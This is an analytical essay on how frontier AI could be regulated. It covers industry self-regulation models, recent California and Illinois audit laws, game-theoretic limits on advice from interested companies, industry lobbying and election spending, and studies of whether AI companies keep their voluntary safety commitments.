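In the stockbroking and electricity models, the industry helps to run the body that writes the rules. Gadinis prefers the model that accountants eventually adopted. In 1973 their professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and the profession ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the people writing the standards began working full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and started drawing salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the standards board, but it has no say over the content of the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require them.

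For AI, Gadinis wants a written standard that frontier developers must meet, and auditors who verify that they do. A board like the one in London couldn't fine anyone. The London board's accounting standards bind companies because governments require companies to use them, so an AI standard would also need a law requiring developers to follow it.

Accounting standards also define only how a company measures its profit, not how much profit is enough. A similar board for AI could make companies' break-in figures comparable, but somebody else would still have to set the limit.

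The standards for auditing AI companies also need work. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that separate efforts to write them are harmful because they produce inconsistent rules that go out of date, and it proposes a permanent board to keep the standards up to date. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on AVERI, a new non-profit that is drafting standards for audits of frontier developers. Its founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI and says nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts.

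### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed using several private regulators instead of one. Under their proposal, which they call regulatory markets, the government sets the outcome and licenses private organisations to achieve it. Developers must buy regulation from one of these organisations, which compete for their business.

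Hadfield wrote a recent version of the proposal with Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that companies have technical knowledge that governments lack, but that deciding which risks to accept is a question of values, which only a government can answer on the public's behalf. The government might decide, for example, that no more than two in a hundred break-in attempts may succeed. Licensed verifiers would each propose a way to test this, and the developer would hire one to design and run the tests. Competition could improve the methods. If one verifier needs three weeks for a test and another can do it equally well in three days, the faster one deserves to win the client.

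| | Thomas's industry body | Electricity-grid model | Accounting model | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the technical rules | Industry body with some independent directors | Industry body | Full-time experts with no industry posts | Competing verifiers, to meet the government's targets |
| Who approves them | Federal agency, which can also change them | Federal commission, which can send them back | The board itself; regulators can veto its members | Government, when it licenses a verifier |
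| Who pays | Members, through fees | Power companies and their customers | A foundation | Each developer pays its verifier |
| Who punishes | Industry body, with appeal to the agency | Industry body, with review by the commission | Public regulators | Government, which can revoke a verifier's licence |

### What California and Illinois have enacted

California has passed a much weaker version of Hadfield and Freedman's plan. Fathom sponsored the bill, SB 813, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. As first written, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators replaced this scheme with a state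 commission on AI safety, then dropped the commission too.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the pared-down bill on 9 September. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer hires one and is later sued over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

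A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The state must open a register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only auditors on it may check an AI company's compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't review their own earlier work or have financial ties that would impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for ten years. Auditors who break the rules can lose their place on the register, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general.

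An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The official summary of the final version, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply for one as soon as the audit ends.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and open the register during 2027. (Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December for the register.) He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier developers and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

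OpenAI supported both laws, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported, and called for mandatory national requirements as well. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI's support is consistent with its other statements, but it committed the company to little, since neither law makes OpenAI hire an auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but the two laws still allow companies to assess themselves.

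Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It was the first US law to make large frontier developers pay for an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on the large ones. It also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026).

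The law firm Latham & Watkins describes these as compliance audits. The developer writes the safety framework it has to comply with, so a developer that promises less is less likely to violate it, as under California's SB 53.

The three laws may matter more as a basis for later rules. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and expects more rules to follow. A later law that made audits compulsory in California could use the register immediately.

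### Would competing auditors go easy on their clients?

A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Suppose two licensed verifiers test the same model. One hires experienced hackers, who break in on five of every hundred attempts, and the other hires beginners, who break in on one. A developer in a hurry will prefer the second verifier. SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out a crude bribe, but the developer can still replace a strict verifier the following year.

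Hadfield and Freedman rely on the government's power to revoke licences. Suppose a verifier expects its licence to bring in $50 million of profit over the years, and could earn an extra $3 million by being lenient with clients. If getting caught would cost it the full $50 million, leniency is profitable only when the chance of getting caught is below 6 per cent.

Thomas objects that to catch a lenient verifier, the government would have to develop and run its own tests, repeating the work it had licensed others to do. But in this example, the government could deter leniency by repeating only about one test in sixteen, chosen at random, as long as its testers were good enough to expose a weak test.

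The threat of losing a licence is weaker when there are few verifiers. If only three organisations can test frontier models and one loses its licence, its clients may have to wait months for the other two. Those clients would then lobby the government to forgive the verifier.

Thomas also discusses a related proposal in which companies that join a certified private regulator get protection from lawsuits. If the regulator loses its certificate because of one member's safety failure, every member loses that protection, so they all have a reason to choose a strict regulator. Thomas doubts that this would work for a regulator with only a few members, because they would put little pressure on each other.

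Protection from lawsuits also makes lenient auditing more harmful. Ohio legislators have introduced a bill that, like the first version of SB 813, would have courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care. If a lenient verifier passed a model and a criminal used it to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would have to overcome that presumption to win damages. California's final wording is better for the hospital, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

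In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. A public agency could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, an approach that made pollution auditors in India more accurate in one experiment. Thomas's design avoids the problem if the industry body does the auditing itself, because a developer could not switch to another auditor.

### Would the members control the rules?

Developers that can't leave an industry body have a strong incentive to try to control it. Thomas would give each member a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. He expects about a dozen members, so the board would need at least thirteen independent directors to outvote them.

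The SEC requires an independent majority at FINRA, but this may change. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, which would undo a safeguard that followed a 1996 enforcement action. Bureaucracy Times is an obscure site, so the claim needs confirming. If it is correct, it shows that an industry may still be trying to regain control of its regulator thirty years later.

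Thomas replies that any form of regulation can suffer from capture, and that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. An industry body would at least have to propose its rules in public, where potential competitors could object. He also wants strong protection for whistleblowers. He thinks large developers couldn't use compliance costs to keep out rivals, because building a frontier model already costs billions.

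But a rule can ruin a company while costing its competitors little. Suppose seven of twelve members run their models only on their own computers, while the other five let people download theirs. A rule that developers must be able to switch off every copy of a model would cost the seven almost nothing and force the other five to stop offering downloads. It might be a good rule, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copies. But the seven would gain from it whether it was good or not, so their votes would be poor evidence of its merits.

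Gadinis's full-time board does better here because its members would have no employer to protect, though they would still depend on developers for information. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a board's make-up has never been enough to secure its independence. It wants institutions with a record of serving the public to run the evaluations, and suggests pairing RAND, which does classified security research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group.

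Other critics would limit what such a body may do. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation but says it can never be all of it. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

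### Could the supervisor refuse a bad rule?

The public supervisor has to recognise and reject bad rules, whoever sits on the board. Thomas argues for a private body partly because the government struggles to hire people who understand frontier models, but the agency supervising that body would have the same trouble. Thomas suggests drawing on the expertise now at CAISI, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

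Even an established supervisor can run short of staff. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that hundreds of employees left the SEC last year. A bill would move FINRA's powers into the SEC, but people in the industry doubt that the agency could take on the work.

Rejecting a rule takes less expertise than writing one. Officials can reject a flawed break-in test without inventing a better one if a rival developer or a university researcher explains in public what is wrong with it. This is a good argument for the open comment period in Thomas's plan, but he would let the industry body update its tests immediately, before anyone could comment, as a minor change that the agency could suspend later.

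However, changing the test can matter more than changing the limit. If the body switched to a simulated network that was harder to break into, the developer could pass with the same leaky filter.

Congress can also decide how far a supervisor should defer to the private body it oversees. The law on the electricity grid requires the federal commission to give "due weight" to the industry body's technical expertise, but forbids it to defer on how a standard affects competition. A similar clause for AI would suit the rule about switching off every copy, because officials could examine the rule's effect on rivals without matching the expertise of the developers' engineers.

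Even a skilled supervisor could reject rules for bad reasons, because the agency in Thomas's plan would answer to the president. Public comment and the courts would offer some protection. Limiting regulators to a veto over appointments, as in the accounting model, would offer more protection, but then no official could stop the board from switching to the easier test.

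## How far a company's interest bends its advice

All AI regulation depends on what developers report about their own models, whether an agency, an industry body or the companies write the rules. A company that earns money from a model has a reason to understate how much protection it needs. Economists have calculated, under simple assumptions, how large the resulting error could be, and the companies' lobbying and political donations give some idea of which way they lean in practice.

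### Spending on safety when other people bear the harm

A company usually pays for only part of the harm that its products might do. Call that share λ (the Greek letter lambda), so that λ is 10 per cent if the company would lose $1 for every $10 of damage, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. Suppose also that each outlay of h dollars on safety halves the risk. The company will then spend less than would be best for society, and the shortfall is

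h × log₂(1/λ)

Society gains from another dollar of safety work as long as it prevents more than a dollar of expected damage. Each dollar prevents less than the one before, because it removes a fixed fraction of a shrinking risk. A company with a λ of 10 per cent counts only a tenth of the damage it prevents, so it stops when the remaining risk is still ten times the level at which society would stop. Reaching society's level would take log₂(10), or about 3.32, more halvings of the risk. If each halving costs $100 million, the company underspends by about $332 million.

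For example, suppose that the expected damage would be $10 billion if the company did no safety work. The best amount for society would be $611.5 million of safety spending, which would cut the expected damage to about $144 million. Left to itself, the company spends $279.3 million and leaves expected damage of about $1.44 billion. If stricter liability doubled the company's share of the harm to 20 per cent, the company would pay for only one more halving of the expected damage, and its spending would still be $232 million too low.

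The formula assumes that every halving costs the same and that the company knows the risk and cares only about money. It leaves out that safety work can win customers who want reliable models, which would make the shortfall smaller, and can delay a release during a race with competitors, which would make it larger. The formula also stops working if λ is so low that the company spends nothing, which in this example happens below about 1.4 per cent. Nobody has measured λ or h for a frontier developer, so $332 million is only an illustration.

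### What an interested expert can credibly say

A government that knew a company's figure was always $332 million too low could add $332 million. But a company that expected this would report a lower figure, the government would add more, and soon the figure would mean nothing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information still gets through when both sides anticipate these adjustments.

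Suppose Congress has to decide how many days, from 0 to 100, a developer must test a model before release. The developer knows the right number, while Congress considers every number equally likely. Congress's loss is the square of its error, so being wrong by 20 days is four times as bad as being wrong by 10. The developer wants 5 days fewer than the right number, and Congress knows this. If we measure the 100 days on a scale from 0 to 1, the developer's bias, b, is 0.05.

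The developer can't credibly name an exact number, but it can credibly give one of three vague answers, which are "up to 53 days", "53 to 87" and "more than 87". Congress then picks the middle of the range the developer gives, which is 27, 70 or 93 days. If the right number is 60, the developer would like 55, and it tells the truth because 70 is closer to 55 than 27 is. With four possible answers, it would sometimes gain by lying. In general, the number of credible answers is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the developer's bias as a fraction of the full range. Here the bias is 5 days out of 100, or 0.05, so the formula gives 0.6 for three answers and 1.2 for four.

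Congress learns much more from the answer "more than 87 days", which covers only 13 days of the scale, than from "up to 53 days", which covers more than half of it. So Congress should learn little when a company that prefers light rules asks for them. It learns more from a request for strict rules, because the company would rather not make that request.

Congress could also let the developer choose the number, or choose it without asking anyone, in which case Congress's best guess is 50 days. The table gives the expected loss on the scale from 0 to 1, with the typical error in days (the square root of the loss) in brackets.

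| How the number is chosen | Developer wants 5 days fewer (b = 0.05) | Developer wants 30 days fewer (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Congress asks, then decides | 0.016 (13 days) | 0.083 (29 days) |
| The developer decides | 0.0025 (5 days) | 0.09 (30 days) |
| Congress decides without asking | 0.083 (29 days) | 0.083 (29 days) |

With a small bias, Congress does best by letting the developer decide, since it gets all of the developer's knowledge and loses only 5 days. This supports the view of a contributor to Semafor's *Debatable*, who said in April that shutting companies out of the process "sets the table for ignorant policy". With a bias of 30 days, no answer from the developer is credible, so asking is useless. Letting the developer decide is then the worst choice, though only slightly worse than guessing. The two are equally bad at a bias of about 29 days.

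*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) found more generally that someone who lacks information should hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is large compared with their uncertainty. If officials know only that the right safety budget is between zero and $5 billion, the $332 million shortfall is a bias of about 0.07, and the company's choice will be much better than their guess. If they can narrow the range to between zero and $1 billion, the bias is 0.33, and they would do better to pick $500 million themselves. The case for leaving decisions to companies therefore gets weaker as governments learn more about AI.

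Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. That seems to count against Amodei's plan, in which an agency could block a model, but these results assume that the government can't check anything it hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that assumption with another group of models, in which advisers can withhold information but not lie. If a developer can prove that its model broke into a test network only twice in a hundred attempts, it will want to. Congress can then assume that a developer who stays silent has a worse result, so a developer with three break-ins has a reason to speak up too. So an inspector who can verify test results may improve even the advice that nobody checks.

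A second adviser can also help. In 2001 Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that a decision-maker gains nothing from consulting a second expert with the same bias as the first, but always gains if their biases are opposite. An intermediary can have a similar effect. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a senior official who filters a junior's advice to a minister and whose bias is opposite to the junior's. It finds that, for some degrees of conflict, this makes listening to the advice better than delegating the decision. A cautious agency that passed on developers' advice might do the same for Congress.

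Reputation also matters, because a developer that expects to advise Congress every year has more to lose from a misleading answer than one that expects to influence a single decisive law. In the model, Congress also knows which way the adviser leans, but people disagree about which way AI companies lean. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict, while Warren thinks the companies want hardly any.

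### What companies asked for in public and in private

In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 for a lighter AI Act. OpenAI had argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The final Act broadly followed that approach for general-purpose models. Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but took this back within days.

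These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences only for models above a certain level of capability. But the strict rule would mostly have affected products OpenAI hadn't yet built, while the lenient one covered products it was already selling. A company can sincerely ask for that combination, but it is also the one that would cost the company least.

Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded the French AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Two experts independently brought up his case in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of industry influence. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice when it was finished in 2025, but warned that the Act and the Code could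 slow Europe down.

California's SB 1047 was the clearest test of companies that had called for regulation, because it would have imposed legal duties on them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI, although Congress showed no sign of doing so. Anthropic asked the state to drop the proposed regulator and to limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered xAI.

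Companies were friendlier to the laws that followed, which required less of them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. In New York, Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke well of the weaker version the governor signed.

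OpenAI and Anthropic have differed more on preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws. Three months later Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. His opposition makes the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 harder to explain, though the company said it would change the clause.

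Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cite press reports for this, not their own interviews. OpenAI's record on bills fits their claim, and so to a lesser degree does that of Anthropic, which twice accepted a law after it had become less demanding. These records suggest that a company's general call for regulation is a poor guide to how it will treat a particular bill, though they don't show that either company was lying about wanting rules.

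Companies can also influence rules by recommending who should enforce them. In June OpenAI published a "blueprint" that would make CAISI the main federal regulator of frontier AI. The Los Angeles Times column on AI regulation compares this with the advice Sam Bankman-Fried gave Congress in 2022, when he ran a cryptocurrency exchange and said the Commodity Futures Trading Commission should regulate digital assets. The alternative was the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had more money and was more sceptical of crypto. The columnist fears that CAISI could become a tool of the industry, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium run by its parent agency. That is fairly weak evidence, since many academic institutions belong too. CAISI is also an obvious choice for anyone who wants an agency that already tests models. A better test would be whether OpenAI lobbies for CAISI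 to have the budget and legal powers a regulator needs.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two political networks with money from the AI industry, Leading the Future and Public First, took opposite sides in November's midterm elections. Both worked mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light federal rules in place of varying state laws, while Public First favours stricter oversight.

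The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists Leading the Future's main donors. Arab48, a news site relaying an investigation by The Intercept, reports what Amodei and Anthropic gave.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors with a stake in AI | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, $25 million; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each in 2025 | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, millions to a linked non-profit on condition that it not use the money for elections |
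| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| New York primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in June although the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him. (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's slightly lower total for the two sides, $21.3 million.) Bores said that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. It may also have warned other legislators against writing such laws, but nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. At least two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener (SB 1047 and SB 53) and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats in November with Public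 First's help. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

The number of winners is weak evidence of the money's power, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. It often lost when it took larger risks. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs were defeated. Sledge (2026), in The Intercept's investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the groups changed tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Only 5 per cent of the groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

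Voters also had trouble finding out whose money it was. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network didn't respond to The Intercept's questions. HR NEWS reports that Public First's side also has a transparency problem.

Brockman's money came from him and his wife, not from OpenAI, but he is the company's president and co-wrote the November memo in which OpenAI asked for shared limits. He may have changed his mind. In September, after the summer's hacking incidents, he backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. He could also want both shared limits and a light federal law, since the memo doesn't specify who would enforce the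 limits.

The same question applies to Anthropic's money. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Public First's spending is therefore consistent with both a sincere wish for safety and a commercial interest, and we can't tell from the sums alone which mattered more. Both networks also depend largely on money from the technology industry, and neither wants to stop companies from building more powerful AI.

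### What studies of influence have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024. They approached nobody who was then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They asked the experts which policy goals served the public and what the industry wanted, then showed each one a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

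Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, some experts thought companies' own safety policies and the voluntary commitments of 2023 had become the starting point for regulation. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where officials can't match their knowledge.

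Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. This is some evidence against Sacks's account of capture. But most of the experts also thought US policy had not been captured. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so heavy lobbying alone doesn't count.

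The study shows what a small group of informed people believed in early 2024, before governments were enforcing any rules for general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and found some through personal referrals. The list of mechanisms may have led the experts to mention things they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. The researchers also deliberately left out cases in which industry influence improved policy, so the study doesn't show whether the influence did more harm than good.

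In a more recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 written comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others sent to US agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the comments' citations. It found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations in comments that people had labelled by hand.

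Tran and colleagues found that, in public comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. The researchers had reason to suspect nearly the reverse, that companies would overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Companies were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

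Advice with few citations isn't necessarily wrong, since a developer may know things that nobody has published. But an official can look up a cited study and can't check a bare assertion, which is the problem that Sobel and Crawford's model describes. Companies also reach officials through lobbyists and meetings. According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, in 2023 the industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists in Washington who worked on AI, and it accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held. Lobbyists don't have to publish what they say in private meetings, so nobody outside can check how often they cite evidence.

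Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identify 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and urge the public to treat the problem as an emergency. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. Their catalogue is useful for recognising such arguments, but by Wei and colleagues' definition, an instance of a mechanism counts as capture only if it produces a bad policy. Some of the arguments may also be true, since rules do sometimes stifle innovation.

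### Reasons to give the companies some credit

Some of the evidence suggests interest bends advice less than a cynic would expect. In Sobel and Crawford's model, a company's request for strict rules is informative if the company prefers light ones. Amodei wants an agency to be able to stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an expensive policy to support just to appear responsible. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that he, Altman and Musk also called for more government oversight in September, while President Trump was dismissing efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". They would have kept quiet if they had wanted only the administration's favour.

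The inference fails if the company secretly prefers strict rules because they would hurt its rivals more than itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out rivals in recent decades, which makes this less likely. The observation deserves some weight because it weakens the paper's own case against a central government regulator, which rests partly on the risk of capture. But it describes the industry's past, and frontier developers have far more to gain from keeping out rivals than most software companies did.

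Disagreement between companies helps too. Nvidia and Meta have reasons to play down the dangers of AI, and Anthropic has some reason to stress them. When Huang says that market forces are enough and Amodei says that self-regulation isn't, legislators can ask each of them to answer the other's best evidence. According to Krishna and Morgan's result, legislators should learn more this way than from either executive alone. When the companies' interests coincide, their agreement is much weaker evidence. All six signatories of the Accord would lose from a long pause in AI development, so Congress would learn little from their all opposing one.

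Some executives also warned about AI before they could profit from it. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei published research on preventing AI accidents in 2016, when he worked at Google and Anthropic didn't exist. Huang and Zuckerberg, who run two of the industry's richest companies, have mostly dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. If fear of AI were just good advertising, we would expect more companies like theirs to spread it.

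The early warnings involved some self-interest, because OpenAI used the danger to attract donors and researchers. Altman's statements became more cheerful as his company grew, and by November 2023 he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. He could have honestly changed his mind after years of working with the technology, or he could have been influenced by having a company to protect. We can't tell from outside, but legislators can avoid the problem by asking people with less at stake. Some leading academic researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, also believe that AI could cause human extinction. Their agreement makes the warnings more credible, but it doesn't extend to the companies' proposals. A scientist with no shares in Anthropic may agree that self-improving AI is dangerous without knowing whether 60 days is the right length for a pause.

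### What selling shares to the public changes

Anthropic's shares were trading by the end of November. The company's executives and staff owned valuable stakes before then, so their conflict of interest isn't new. But they now see every day how investors judge their decisions, and they will be able to sell their shares more easily.

This could shorten the period they care about. Suppose a disaster is equally likely in each of the next ten years, and the company would bear 10 per cent of the harm. An executive who plans to sell all her shares after two years is exposed to only a fifth of that, so her own λ is 2 per cent. In the earlier example, she would want the company to spend about $47 million on safety, instead of the $279 million a permanent owner would choose. The effect is smaller if investors can see the danger, because they will pay her less for the shares. How much Anthropic tells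 investors about its risks therefore matters a good deal.

Wider ownership could also help. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company has shares in the businesses that an AI agent might attack, so it bears more of the harm than a founder whose fortune is in Anthropic. Such funds may not press for more safety work, though, since most pay little attention to any one company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. However, under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a hospital could not, even if one of Anthropic's models took down its network.

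Interests other than money can also bend advice. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but the head of a leading developer also has status and influence that a strict regulator would reduce. Selling shares to the public does little about those interests, but it makes financial ones easier to see, because executives of listed American companies must normally report trades in their company's shares within two business days. If an executive sold heavily just before announcing a safety problem, the sale would soon be public.

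The larger benefit is that false statements become more expensive. Investors can sue over those in the prospectus and, once shares are trading, over a deliberate falsehood in a chief executive's essay if it misled them about something important. But warnings about catastrophe are now weaker evidence of what executives believe, because companies list every serious risk in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from such lawsuits. The law also protects opinions and forecasts much more than statements of fact. Amodei would risk a lawsuit if he invented a six-week training delay, but he can be badly wrong about how long a delay the public needs without breaking any securities law.

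## Whether companies keep the safeguards they set for themselves

Frontier developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, so people can now judge them by what they have done as well as by what they say they will do. But companies can fall short in different ways, even when they release the same model. The developer with five break-ins in a hundred would break its promise if it released the model while its published limit was two. If it first raised the limit to six, it would have revised the promise. If it had only ever promised "appropriate" protection, no test result could show that it had failed.

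### What the compliance studies measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on the commitments that the Biden White House collected from 2023. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting the files that contain a trained model, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports can't add up to that.)

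Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, which shows how vague some of the commitments were. A larger problem is that they counted silence as failure. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its files. The scoring can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce any. OpenAI's 83 per cent is therefore the share of questions on which it published good enough evidence. It may have kept a larger or smaller share of its promises.

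The promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024 is easier to check, because they had to publish a document. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral, while IBM and Samsung had produced something narrower. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says all eight failed to honour the commitment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was harsher at the original deadline in February 2025. None of the sixteen companies it tracked received more than a B-minus, and six received an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI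 Companies Fell Short*. All six signatories of the Accord have published a framework, though some were late.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have scored 54, so an unrealistic standard explains only part of the low scores. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, so nobody could later show that they had broken a commitment.

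These scores measure whether a framework mentions a practice, not whether the practice is any good. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped the Abu Dhabi developer G42 write its framework, which came third.

The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI failed, dropping from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In 2023, the institute campaigned for a pause in AI development. Its experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see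 how much they disagreed.

| Accord signatory | White House questions with published evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Content of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Place among nine companies (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
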